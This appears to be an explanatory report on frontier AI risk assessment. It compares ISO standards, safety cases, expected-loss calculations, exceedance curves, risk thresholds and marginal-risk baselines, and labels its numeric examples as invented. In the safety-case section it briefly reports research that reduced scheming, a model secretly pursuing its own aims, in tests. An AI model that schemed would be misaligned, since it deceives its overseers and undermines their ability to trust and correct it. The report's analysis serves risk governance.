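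The guidance also covers devices that change after sale. A model that detects tumours may get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, because the new images differ from those it learned from. Manufacturers should decide in advance what will trigger retraining and when they will go back to an earlier version. ISO also separates the criteria for the model's performance from those for acceptable risk. A tumour detector could pass its accuracy test and still pose an unacceptable risk if most of the tumours it misses are the deadliest ones. ISO wants manufacturers to set the performance criteria before development so that test results cannot influence them.

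However, the guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same exclusion for the published version. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because a language model is a machine-learning model under the guidance's own definitions, and some devices use one only to sort cases into categories. The manufacturer of such a device has to decide whether the guidance applies and justify that decision. ISO 14971 covers software that is a medical device, so it still applies when the software uses a language model, but the manufacturer has less guidance on how to apply it.

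According to NSF, the guidance suits devices that have a limited range of inputs and outputs and give answers somebody can check. A program that labels a photograph of a mole as "suspicious" or "harmless" is one example, since a biopsy can show whether the label was right. The guidance would be hard to extend to frontier models, because a model that will answer any question in any language does not fit that description. NSF found that the guidance, even for the devices it covers, identifies what to worry about but rarely explains how to measure it.

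### What frontier safety cases borrow

Product safety has also influenced frontier AI through the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare these new safety cases with the older tradition and are not very impressed with the new ones. Using Guide 51's definitions of hazard and risk, they find that some of the vocabulary carries over easily. For example, a threat model in AI research seems to correspond to a "hazardous event" in Guide 51. Capability thresholds resemble the safety integrity levels that engineers use to decide how reliable a safety function must be. However, industry standards usually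 define those levels, while AI companies define their own thresholds.

Safety cases for frontier AI, however, lack much of the work behind a traditional safety case. Engineers build a traditional case from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. Frontier AI cases mostly concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and argue from the fact that tests did not find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during testing.

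They argue that developers could analyse residual risk now. In their example of weapons knowledge, a developer cannot remove every dangerous document from its training data. Training the model on human feedback makes it less likely to share what it has learned but does not fully prevent it, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. At each stage, the developer records what risk remains and who accepts it.

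The record would be useful to outsiders, but it would not yet contain a risk as Guide 51 defines it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. These percentages measure how often the behaviour appeared in tests. Estimating the probability of harm would require knowing how often the behaviour would occur in real use and how often it would then injure someone (the equivalent of P2), but neither number is available.

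Extreme severity causes a different problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and no safeguard could make the risk acceptable. They turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop adding safeguards once the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works well for a chemical plant but is less convincing here, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The developer would first have to put a finite value on the severity.

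### ISO 31000 and ISO 14971 compared

The two ISO definitions differ on four points that matter for a frontier developer.

| | ISO 31000 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count? | The organisation's, and other people's if they affect its objectives | Those of anyone the product could injure, and damage to property or the environment |
| Do gains count? | Yes, a risk can be positive | Not as part of the risk, but health benefits can justify a residual risk |
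| What does the assessor measure? | Effects on objectives, usually through events, their consequences and their likelihood | The probability and severity of harm |
| What decision follows? | Whether to avoid, change, share, keep or even seek the risk, given the objectives | Whether to accept the risk, reduce it, justify it by its benefits or abandon the product |

A company can use both standards, as many medical device makers do, with one assessment for the business and another for the product. For the developer of the invented model, an assessment under ISO 14971 would include the attack, even if investigators could never trace it to the company. It would leave out the late launch and the large new customer, which dominated the developer's list under ISO 31000.

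## Can probability and severity be multiplied into one number?

Engineers and insurers routinely multiply probability by severity to get one number, although ISO 14971 defines risk only as a "combination" of the two. The product works well for comparing fairly ordinary risks of the same kind, but less well for frontier AI, where the outcomes that worry people most are rare and extremely severe, and there is no record of how often they happen.

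### Expected loss

The usual method is to multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and add up the results:

expected loss = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + … + (pₙ × dₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome, usually per year, and d is the damage it would do. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, notes that engineers often put the damage in money, in which case the risk comes out in euros per year. For the invented model, the damage is in deaths and there is only one bad outcome, an attack that kills 10,000 people. With the model released, the expected loss is

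0.006 × 10,000 = 60 deaths per year.

Very different situations can have the same expected loss.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frequent, smaller disaster | 60% | 100 | 60 | 99.99% |
| The attack, with the new model released | 0.6% | 10,000 | 60 | 5.8% |
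| An event that kills everyone alive | 0.00000075% | 8 billion | 60 | 0.0000075% |

The argument for treating these rows as equal is decent, but it relies on a long run, and there is no long run after the event in the last row. If every death matters equally, someone who makes many independent decisions and always picks the lowest expected loss will keep deaths as low as possible in the long run. An insurer with 100,000 policies is right to reason this way.

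The rows also differ in how much people can learn from experience. A disaster with a 60% chance per year will almost certainly happen within ten years, and investigators can then work out what went wrong. At 0.6%, there is a 94% chance that ten years pass without an attack. Those years would look the same if the model were harmless, so a developer can't count on events to correct its estimate.

The figure of 60 deaths also doesn't show how reliable the estimate is. If the developer's experts think the yearly chance of an attack could be between 0.06% and 6%, the expected loss could be between 6 and 600 deaths. Multiplication also fails if extinction counts as infinitely severe, the case that Feakins and colleagues raise.

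### Scenarios and curves

An alternative is to keep probability and severity apart. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the risk consultants Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that a risk analysis should answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

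R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) describes "probability times consequence" as a working definition of risk, used particularly by the nuclear power industry and its US regulator. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this definition because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred "probability *and* consequence".

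A long list of triplets is hard to read, so the analyst turns it into a curve, often called an exceedance curve, by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst one backwards. Each point on the curve gives the probability of at least a certain amount of damage. Suppose the hypothetical model posed two smaller dangers as well as the virus, and that at most one of the three could happen in a year.

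| Scenario (all figures invented) | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital network | 20% | 10 | 22.6% |
| Chemical attack | 2% | 500 | 2.6% |
| Release of an engineered virus | 0.6% | 10,000 | 0.6% |

The expected loss is now 2 + 10 + 60 = 72 deaths per year. The right-hand column is more informative than this total because it shows that a year with ten or more deaths is fairly likely and a year with 10,000 is not.

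Kaplan and Garrick thought even one curve was not enough, because the analyst is unsure of the probabilities and each plausible set of them gives a different curve. A full description of the risk therefore needs a family of curves. If there are two kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, each curve becomes a surface. The analyst can then describe the risk without deciding how many dollars a life is worth, though somebody may still have to decide that later.

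Kaplan and Garrick also addressed a possible objection to a safety study of nuclear reactors, that any analysis covers only some of an infinite list of possible accidents and that the real danger lies in the ones nobody thought of. They accepted that the list can't be completed, but not that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of the alternatives would be incomplete too. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the evidence, including the absence of any such accident so far. Frontier developers mostly start from a fixed list of dangers, so they could use a similar category, although a short history without catastrophes is weak evidence about new abilities.

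A risk threshold corresponds to a point on such a graph. It has the form

P(harm of at least S) ≤ p,

where S is a severity and p is the highest probability that the developer or regulator will accept. This form can handle extinction, because it needs only the probability of the event and not a finite value for its severity. With a single pair of numbers, however, an attack that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 10 million count the same, as long as both are above S. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), report that regulators who set limits on deaths more often use several pairs.

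For example, suppose a regulator allows at most a 30% yearly chance of 10 or more deaths, a 3% chance of 500 or more and a 0.01% chance of 10,000 or more. The model in the table meets the first two limits, but its chance of causing 10,000 or more deaths is 60 times the third limit. If the regulator had instead set a single limit of 100 expected deaths per year, the model would have passed.

### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

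Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of the product or the curve. Like the device makers' chart, it sets levels of probability against levels of severity, and each cell has a rating such as "medium" or "high". A matrix is quick to fill in and needs no exact figures, but it can rank the smaller of two risks above the larger.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates this with an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both spills would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity, so its overall rating is medium. The ten-pound spill counts as marginal or critical, so its rating is high. But the small spills add up to

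5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, per week,

which is more than five times as much fuel. Nobody could defend the ranking by saying that they worry more about rare disasters, because both machines leak every week.

The same thing can happen with AI risks. A matrix might define "unlikely" as below 1% per year, "possible" as 1% to 10%, and "severe" as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. An attack with a 0.9% annual chance of killing 9,000 people would be unlikely and severe, with an expected loss of 81 deaths per year. An attack with a 1.1% annual chance of killing 1,100 people would be possible and severe, so it would get the higher rating, although its expected loss is about 12 deaths per year. Two risks in the same cell can differ even more, by a factor of almost 100 in expected loss if each level spans a factor of ten.

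### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in US aviation is probably the best-known risk threshold. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where it came from. Regulators started from accident statistics and accepted that about 10% of the accidents were due to the aircraft's systems, which meant about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. They set a target of less than one. Then they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target among them:

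1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit of one in a billion applies to each type of failure, and the target for the aircraft's systems as a whole is 100 times less strict. The limit therefore depends on a rough count of the types of failure.

The figure comes from guidance and is not in the law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation that defines the terms, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), describes an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The FAA replaced its 1988 guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers don't have to follow the new guidance if they can show in some other way that they comply with the regulation.

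Koessler and colleagues report that in British nuclear safety, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. In between, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. According to *The new safety assessment principles*, the consultancy Risktec's account of an earlier revision of Britain's nuclear safety principles, all the numerical criteria except the explicit legal limits became targets to meet as far as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is now revising the principles again and has put *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) out for consultation.

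These limits can't simply be copied for AI, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on whose risk is measured. The invented model's 60 expected deaths per year, spread over 8 billion people, give each person about a 1 in 133 million chance of being killed each year. This would be well within the range that the British standard for individuals treats as broadly acceptable.

Regulators therefore often set a separate limit for events that kill many people at once, which Koessler and colleagues call a "societal risk threshold". These limits vary widely. In a survey they cite, the British limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths in the transport of dangerous substances were 1 in 10,000 per year for unacceptable risk and 1 in 1,000,000 for acceptable risk. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter. The invented model has a 0.6% chance of an attack that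 kills 10,000 people, which is 60 times the British limit for unacceptable risk at 1,000 deaths. Even if the developer counts only the 0.1 percentage points that the new model adds, the risk is ten times that limit.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Limits of this kind are rare in frontier AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the thresholds that companies have published since the Seoul summit as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Some frameworks specify how severe a harm must be, which is only part of a risk threshold. OpenAI's, for instance, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave that framework only 10% for quantifying its risk tolerance because it doesn't give a probability for such harm.

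The main reason is that developers can test a capability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, estimating risk is difficult because there are few past incidents to count, researchers poorly understand how the models work and why they fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how well society could cope.

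The FAA sometimes sets safety requirements without estimating a probability. Its rule on system failures exempts equipment for emergency evacuation, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how probable one is. The FAA instead requires particular design features or proof of reliability. A frontier developer that adds safeguards whenever a model can do something dangerous takes a similar approach, but it usually chooses the requirement itself.

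Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that when companies set capability thresholds, they mostly considered whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who want to carry out an attack have no access to the model. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, since a developer may unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

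They propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it will accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions, but the risk thresholds should get a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable. They argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits.

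The invented model shows how this would work, and why it is hard. Suppose that 20 people a year would try to use the model to grow a virus, and that one in ten of those who succeeded would manage to release it. The model adds 0.1% to the yearly chance of an attack if each of the 20 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of growing the virus with its help:

20 × 1/2,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

If the developer accepts a chance of at most 0.01% per year, each person's chance of success has to fall to 1 in 20,000. No experiment could measure this directly. If 100 novices used the model and all of them failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 3%. The developer would have to test easier intermediate steps and show that its safeguards stop most attempts, so the capability threshold would depend heavily on judgement even though it came from a precise limit.

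Koessler and colleagues see other advantages in stating a limit. A limit set in advance is harder to loosen after a bad result, as with medical devices. A regulator can also limit risk without prescribing particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date. However, a company that cannot move the limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies break an attack into steps and ask different assessors about each one, so that no assessor can easily skew the overall estimate.

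Someone must also decide where to set the limit. Most regulators appear to have copied theirs from other industries. Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated how much benefit justifies the risk of one death in aviation, using airline revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would be a poor guide for AI, because the benefit of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue.

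### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Several groups have tried to produce the missing estimates. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state units.

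For each kind of attack, they estimate the yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The analysis starts with a world where attackers make little or no use of AI, then estimates how each factor would change if they had a model that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Every estimate comes with a range, and a computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

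Multiplying four factors makes the result sensitive to small changes in each. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. An expert who overestimated each factor by 50% would also overestimate the expected damage by a factor of about five.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and revised them after a discussion. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five invented expert personalities, and had one human expert check for implausible values.

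With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for elite espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. The team also attributes the fall to an artefact, because the language model's ranges tended to be narrower than those for the world without AI, which lowered the average. The fall is therefore not a good reason to conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

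The human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, this contributed to a more than tenfold difference in the estimates of how much AI increased the total risk. The human experts' distribution was also so lopsided that its average lay above the middle half of the estimates. The expected loss therefore depended mostly on a few very bad possibilities, and on its own it would give a misleading idea of what the experts thought was typical. The team does not yet recommend using the exact numbers for decisions.

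*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear industry. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the paths from each hazard to harm, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the probability of harm in this method as the product of three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Assessors choose from bands that span orders of magnitude instead of giving exact figures, and combine probability with severity in a ten-level matrix. Broad bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but multiplying the probabilities still compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

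GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters a narrower question in a pilot survey. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the typical respondent thought that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 would roughly triple. The typical respondent also thought expected yearly damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The first estimate is a point on the exceedance curve, and the second is an average. Both assume that AI gives attackers this ability, and neither includes the probability that it will.

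In the broadest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 areas of risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 areas if current trends continue. With pragmatic safeguards, their estimates were still above 10% in five areas and above 5% in all of them. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The areas overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply this figure, but it suggests that asking about each risk separately can produce estimates that look odd together. The examples of catastrophic harm also differed greatly in severity. They included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses, and treating those as equivalent would value a life at about $100,000.

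### Are these numbers just guesses?

Probability and severity can to a large extent be multiplied into one number, but the result can depend on unreliable expert judgements. SaferAI's experts differed widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the figure for a world without it, and the expert may have overlooked that figure. A calculation with thousands of random draws can make such judgements look more scientific than they are, and Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will use it to give convenient results a "veneer of plausibility".

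A critic quoted in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about its work, guessed that it would be better to describe an AI model to experts in detail and ask them directly what attackers could do with it. The objection has some force, since experts had complained that the test task they were given was not really relevant to the attack step they had to assess. SaferAI replied that it is adding other evidence to its risk models, such as incident reports and more realistic tests. It also agreed that loss of human control over AI is very different from the nuclear accidents for which engineers developed these methods.

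The argument for using numbers anyway is that probabilities exist to express incomplete knowledge, so a lack of data is no reason to avoid them. Kaplan and Garrick define a probability as a measure of how confident somebody is, and distinguish it from a frequency, which somebody can count. Anyone can understand how confident to be of drawing a coupon numbered 6 or lower from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, and an expert who puts the chance of an attack at 0.6% is claiming the same degree of confidence that one will happen.

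A developer that releases a model without putting a number on its risk has still guessed that the risk is low enough. If the developer calls an attack "unlikely", it may mean 10% or one in a million. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures at least let experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects 20 attackers a year and another expects 2,000, they can look for evidence about how many attackers there are instead of arguing about whether the model is dangerous.

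They also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to detect. If a model of cybercrime predicts ten times as much damage and actual losses barely change, somebody should review the model. This check works for attacks that happen every week but not for the engineered virus, since ten years without one would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance was 0.6% or 0.06%. For risks like that, outsiders can check the assumptions behind the estimate and whether the company set its limit beforehand, but they are unlikely to learn whether the probability was right.

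## Against what baseline is marginal risk measured?

Many developers avoid having to estimate the total chance of a catastrophe by estimating a difference instead:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline.

The baseline might be a world without AI, or today's world, including all rival models. Two developers who agree on all the facts can therefore report very different marginal risks for the same model if they use different baselines.

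### The debate over open models

Marginal risk became a common idea in frontier AI largely through a dispute about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or take it back. Some researchers argued that publishing weights would help people run scams or build biological weapons. Others thought criminals could already do most of this without AI.

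*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, reports that an early policy brief advised people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this advice into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They point out that an open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but that this is less alarming because the same information is on the internet.

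Their method has six steps. Suppose people worry that criminals will use an open model to write emails that seem to come from a victim's colleague.

1. Identify the threat, including who the criminals are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences. A spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
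4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, for example with better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two risks. They found that open models added little risk in automatically finding software weaknesses, because attackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the same tools to fix the weaknesses first, and there was no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for those without any skill, and some of the models could run on a phone. Good defences were also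 hard to find.

These verdicts date from February 2024. The low rating for software weaknesses relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it needs rechecking before anyone applies it to today's models.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. These gaps helped explain why researchers kept disagreeing, since one group might have been describing what a model could do and another what it added. The gaps did not make the studies wrong.

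The method's designers acknowledge that it covers only known dangers and provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of releasing a model. It is therefore not a complete method for deciding whether to release one.

The idea spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by how much a release would increase or decrease a risk relative to existing alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the section on open-weight models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. The framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, weighs openness against its marginal risks at each stage of risk management.

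### The European transport rule

Other industries used the same idea long before AI developers did. A well-known example in European transport is GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", or "globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). In the formula, the baseline is the best existing system and the limit on marginal risk is zero.

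"Globally" here means "overall". Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in risk management, under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A driverless train, for example, might cause some accidents through software faults but prevent more accidents caused by tired drivers.

One reason a developer can't just rely on GAMAB's good reputation is that a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to the models already available. Passengers are no worse off if the new train is as safe as the old one, but if a new AI model is as dangerous as the old one, there may now be two dangerous models.

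Second, GAMAB's baseline can only become safer, because each new system has to be at least as safe as the last. If an AI developer allows each new model to add a small amount of risk, its baseline can become less safe with each release. The invented model from the earlier sections would fail GAMAB against any baseline in the example, because it raises the yearly chance of an attack even compared with today's market.

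### The baselines in use

There are five main candidates for the baseline, most of which Williams and colleagues list. Each has a weakness.

| Baseline | What the developer compares the model with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Today's world without language models | Nobody can observe this world any more |
| A fixed past date | The technology available in, say, 2023 | Other things have changed since then |
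| The developer's previous model | The version that the new one replaces | Many small steps can add up to a large one |
| Rivals' models | What other developers already offer | The baseline rises whenever a rival releases something more dangerous |
| Human performance | People doing the same task | Doing a task well is not the same as causing little harm |

A baseline set at a past date is easy to confuse with a baseline of no AI. Suppose laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, and this alone has raised the yearly chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.3%. A developer that uses 2023 as its baseline would wrongly attribute the extra 0.1 percentage points to AI. A developer that uses a no-AI baseline would avoid this error, but it would have to estimate what today's world would be like without AI. Murray and colleagues, for example, estimate the risk without language models from historical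 frequencies, case studies and incident reports.

For the third baseline, Williams and colleagues cite tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is convenient because the developer has both the old and new models and can give them the same tests. A developer can also raise this baseline by itself more easily than the others, by releasing models more often.

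Human performance is the natural baseline when AI takes over part of somebody's job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a test on 200 made-up cases in which assessors judge bids for a contract. Normally two people assess each bid, but in the new process one person works with an AI system. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI system, so the marginal risk was slightly negative. However, this measures only consistency, so it would not detect a mistake that both assessors always make.

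Frontier developers use different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the policies of the Forum's six members as of June 2025. At that time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards. Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Amazon compared its models with existing tools and public research, but Williams and colleagues could not tell whether this included rivals' models.

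Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and might include, for example, only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which they used.

Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a "post-AI" baseline should include the developer's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If it includes both, releasing a dangerous model makes the developer's next model look safer.

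### One model, three results

The invented model shows how much the baseline matters. As before, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.2% without language models, 0.5% with today's models and 0.6% with the new one. If a developer or regulator limits the increase to 0.25 percentage points, the new model is within the limit when measured against today's models (an increase of 0.1 points) but over it when measured against a world without language models (an increase of 0.4 points).

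| What the developer measures (all figures invented) | Calculation | Result | Within the limit of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 0.6% | 0.6% | No |
| Marginal risk, pre-AI baseline | 0.6% − 0.2% | 0.4 points | No |
| Marginal risk, post-AI baseline | 0.6% − 0.5% | 0.1 points | Yes |

The three results are 60, 40 and 10 expected deaths per year. The model and the limit are the same in every row, but the developer may release the model only if it measures marginal risk against the post-AI baseline.

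A developer could fairly object to the second row, because 0.3 of the 0.4 points come from models that were already on the market. A new model that added nothing would still get a result of 0.3 points and fail. One could avoid this by treating the new model as the only AI model in the world. If it would then raise the chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.55%, its marginal risk would be 0.35 points, and it would still fail, but because of what the model itself can do. This is closer to what a developer measures when it compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

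It also matters whether the developer reports the increase in percentage points or as a percentage. The new model raises the risk from the current market's 0.5% to 0.6%, which is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Here, 20% sounds worse than it is because the 0.5% baseline is small, whereas a 20% increase in a common crime such as fraud would mean a very large number of extra crimes.

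### How small additions become a large risk

The post-AI baseline has a more serious problem that appears only after several releases. Suppose developers release ten models in succession, starting with the hypothetical one, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack.

| Releases so far (all figures invented) | Total yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest release | Increase since the pre-AI baseline |
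|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | – | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

All ten models are well below the 0.25-point limit, but the total risk has tripled. After the tenth release, such an attack would happen about once every 67 years on average, instead of once every 200. Expected deaths have risen from 50 to 150 per year.

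The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It can happen without any intent to evade the rule, but a developer could also evade it easily. A developer with a model that adds 0.4 points could release it as four upgrades that each add 0.1 points and pass.

Each new model might not add the same amount of risk. An attacker who already has a capable assistant gains little from a second one with the same knowledge, so ten similar models would probably add less than 1 point in total. But developers don't usually release ten similar models. If each new model can do something the last one couldn't, there is no particular reason for the added risk to shrink.

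With a pre-AI baseline, the same limit of 0.25 points caps total risk at 0.45% (0.2% + 0.25 points). Total risk in the example had already passed this cap before the new model arrived. The rule would have stopped an earlier release, or at least required better safeguards for it.

Another option is to keep the limit on each release and add a separate limit on the total, say 1% per year. The first five releases would then pass and the sixth would fail. This stops the total from rising past the limit, but the sixth developer may reasonably object to holding back a model that is no more dangerous than the five before it. Somebody would also have to track the total, which no single developer is well placed to do.

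### Should the baseline be fixed?

The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice as one between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". It uses the second term only for comparisons with a moving baseline, whereas Alaga and Chen use "marginal risk" for comparisons with either a fixed or a moving baseline.

The case for a fixed baseline is that it is consistent and clear. A developer that uses a 2023 baseline knows what its model will be compared with, and outsiders can compare this year's result with last year's. The baseline also does not change if another company releases a model recklessly.

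The Forum has three objections to a fixed baseline. It could hold back a careful developer while its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. Developers might not be able to keep to it for long without industry-wide or international standards. And the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard from 2023 gradually goes out of date.

The last objection is correct, but it justifies only limited changes to a fixed baseline. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, a developer can update its baseline for the equipment and still leave AI models out of it. For the purposes of risk creep, the baseline would still be fixed. The first two objections are mostly about how a fixed baseline would burden developers, which is worth knowing but doesn't affect how likely an attack is. The Forum is an industry body, so its attention to these burdens is unsurprising. To its credit, it also states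 the main objections to a moving baseline, including that irresponsible developers could shift it for everyone.

A moving baseline is better for the narrower question of how much one developer's decision changes public safety. If a dangerous ability is already available to anyone who wants it, withholding a similar model may do little for public safety and deprive people of something useful. A developer that ignores this could spend a great deal on safeguards that attackers avoid by using another model. People also disagree about whether this would justify a developer in weakening its own safeguards.

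Alaga and Chen are more worried about moving baselines, because each model may appear only slightly more dangerous than what came before while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it is unacceptably high. They do not ask developers to stop using marginal risk.

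The Forum leaves the question open but suggests that developers could agree on common practices, such as a commitment to keep standards at least as strict as the current industry level and share enough information about safeguards for others to check. This would stop a developer from falling below its rivals, but if the whole industry is careless, a developer could keep the commitment and still be careless.

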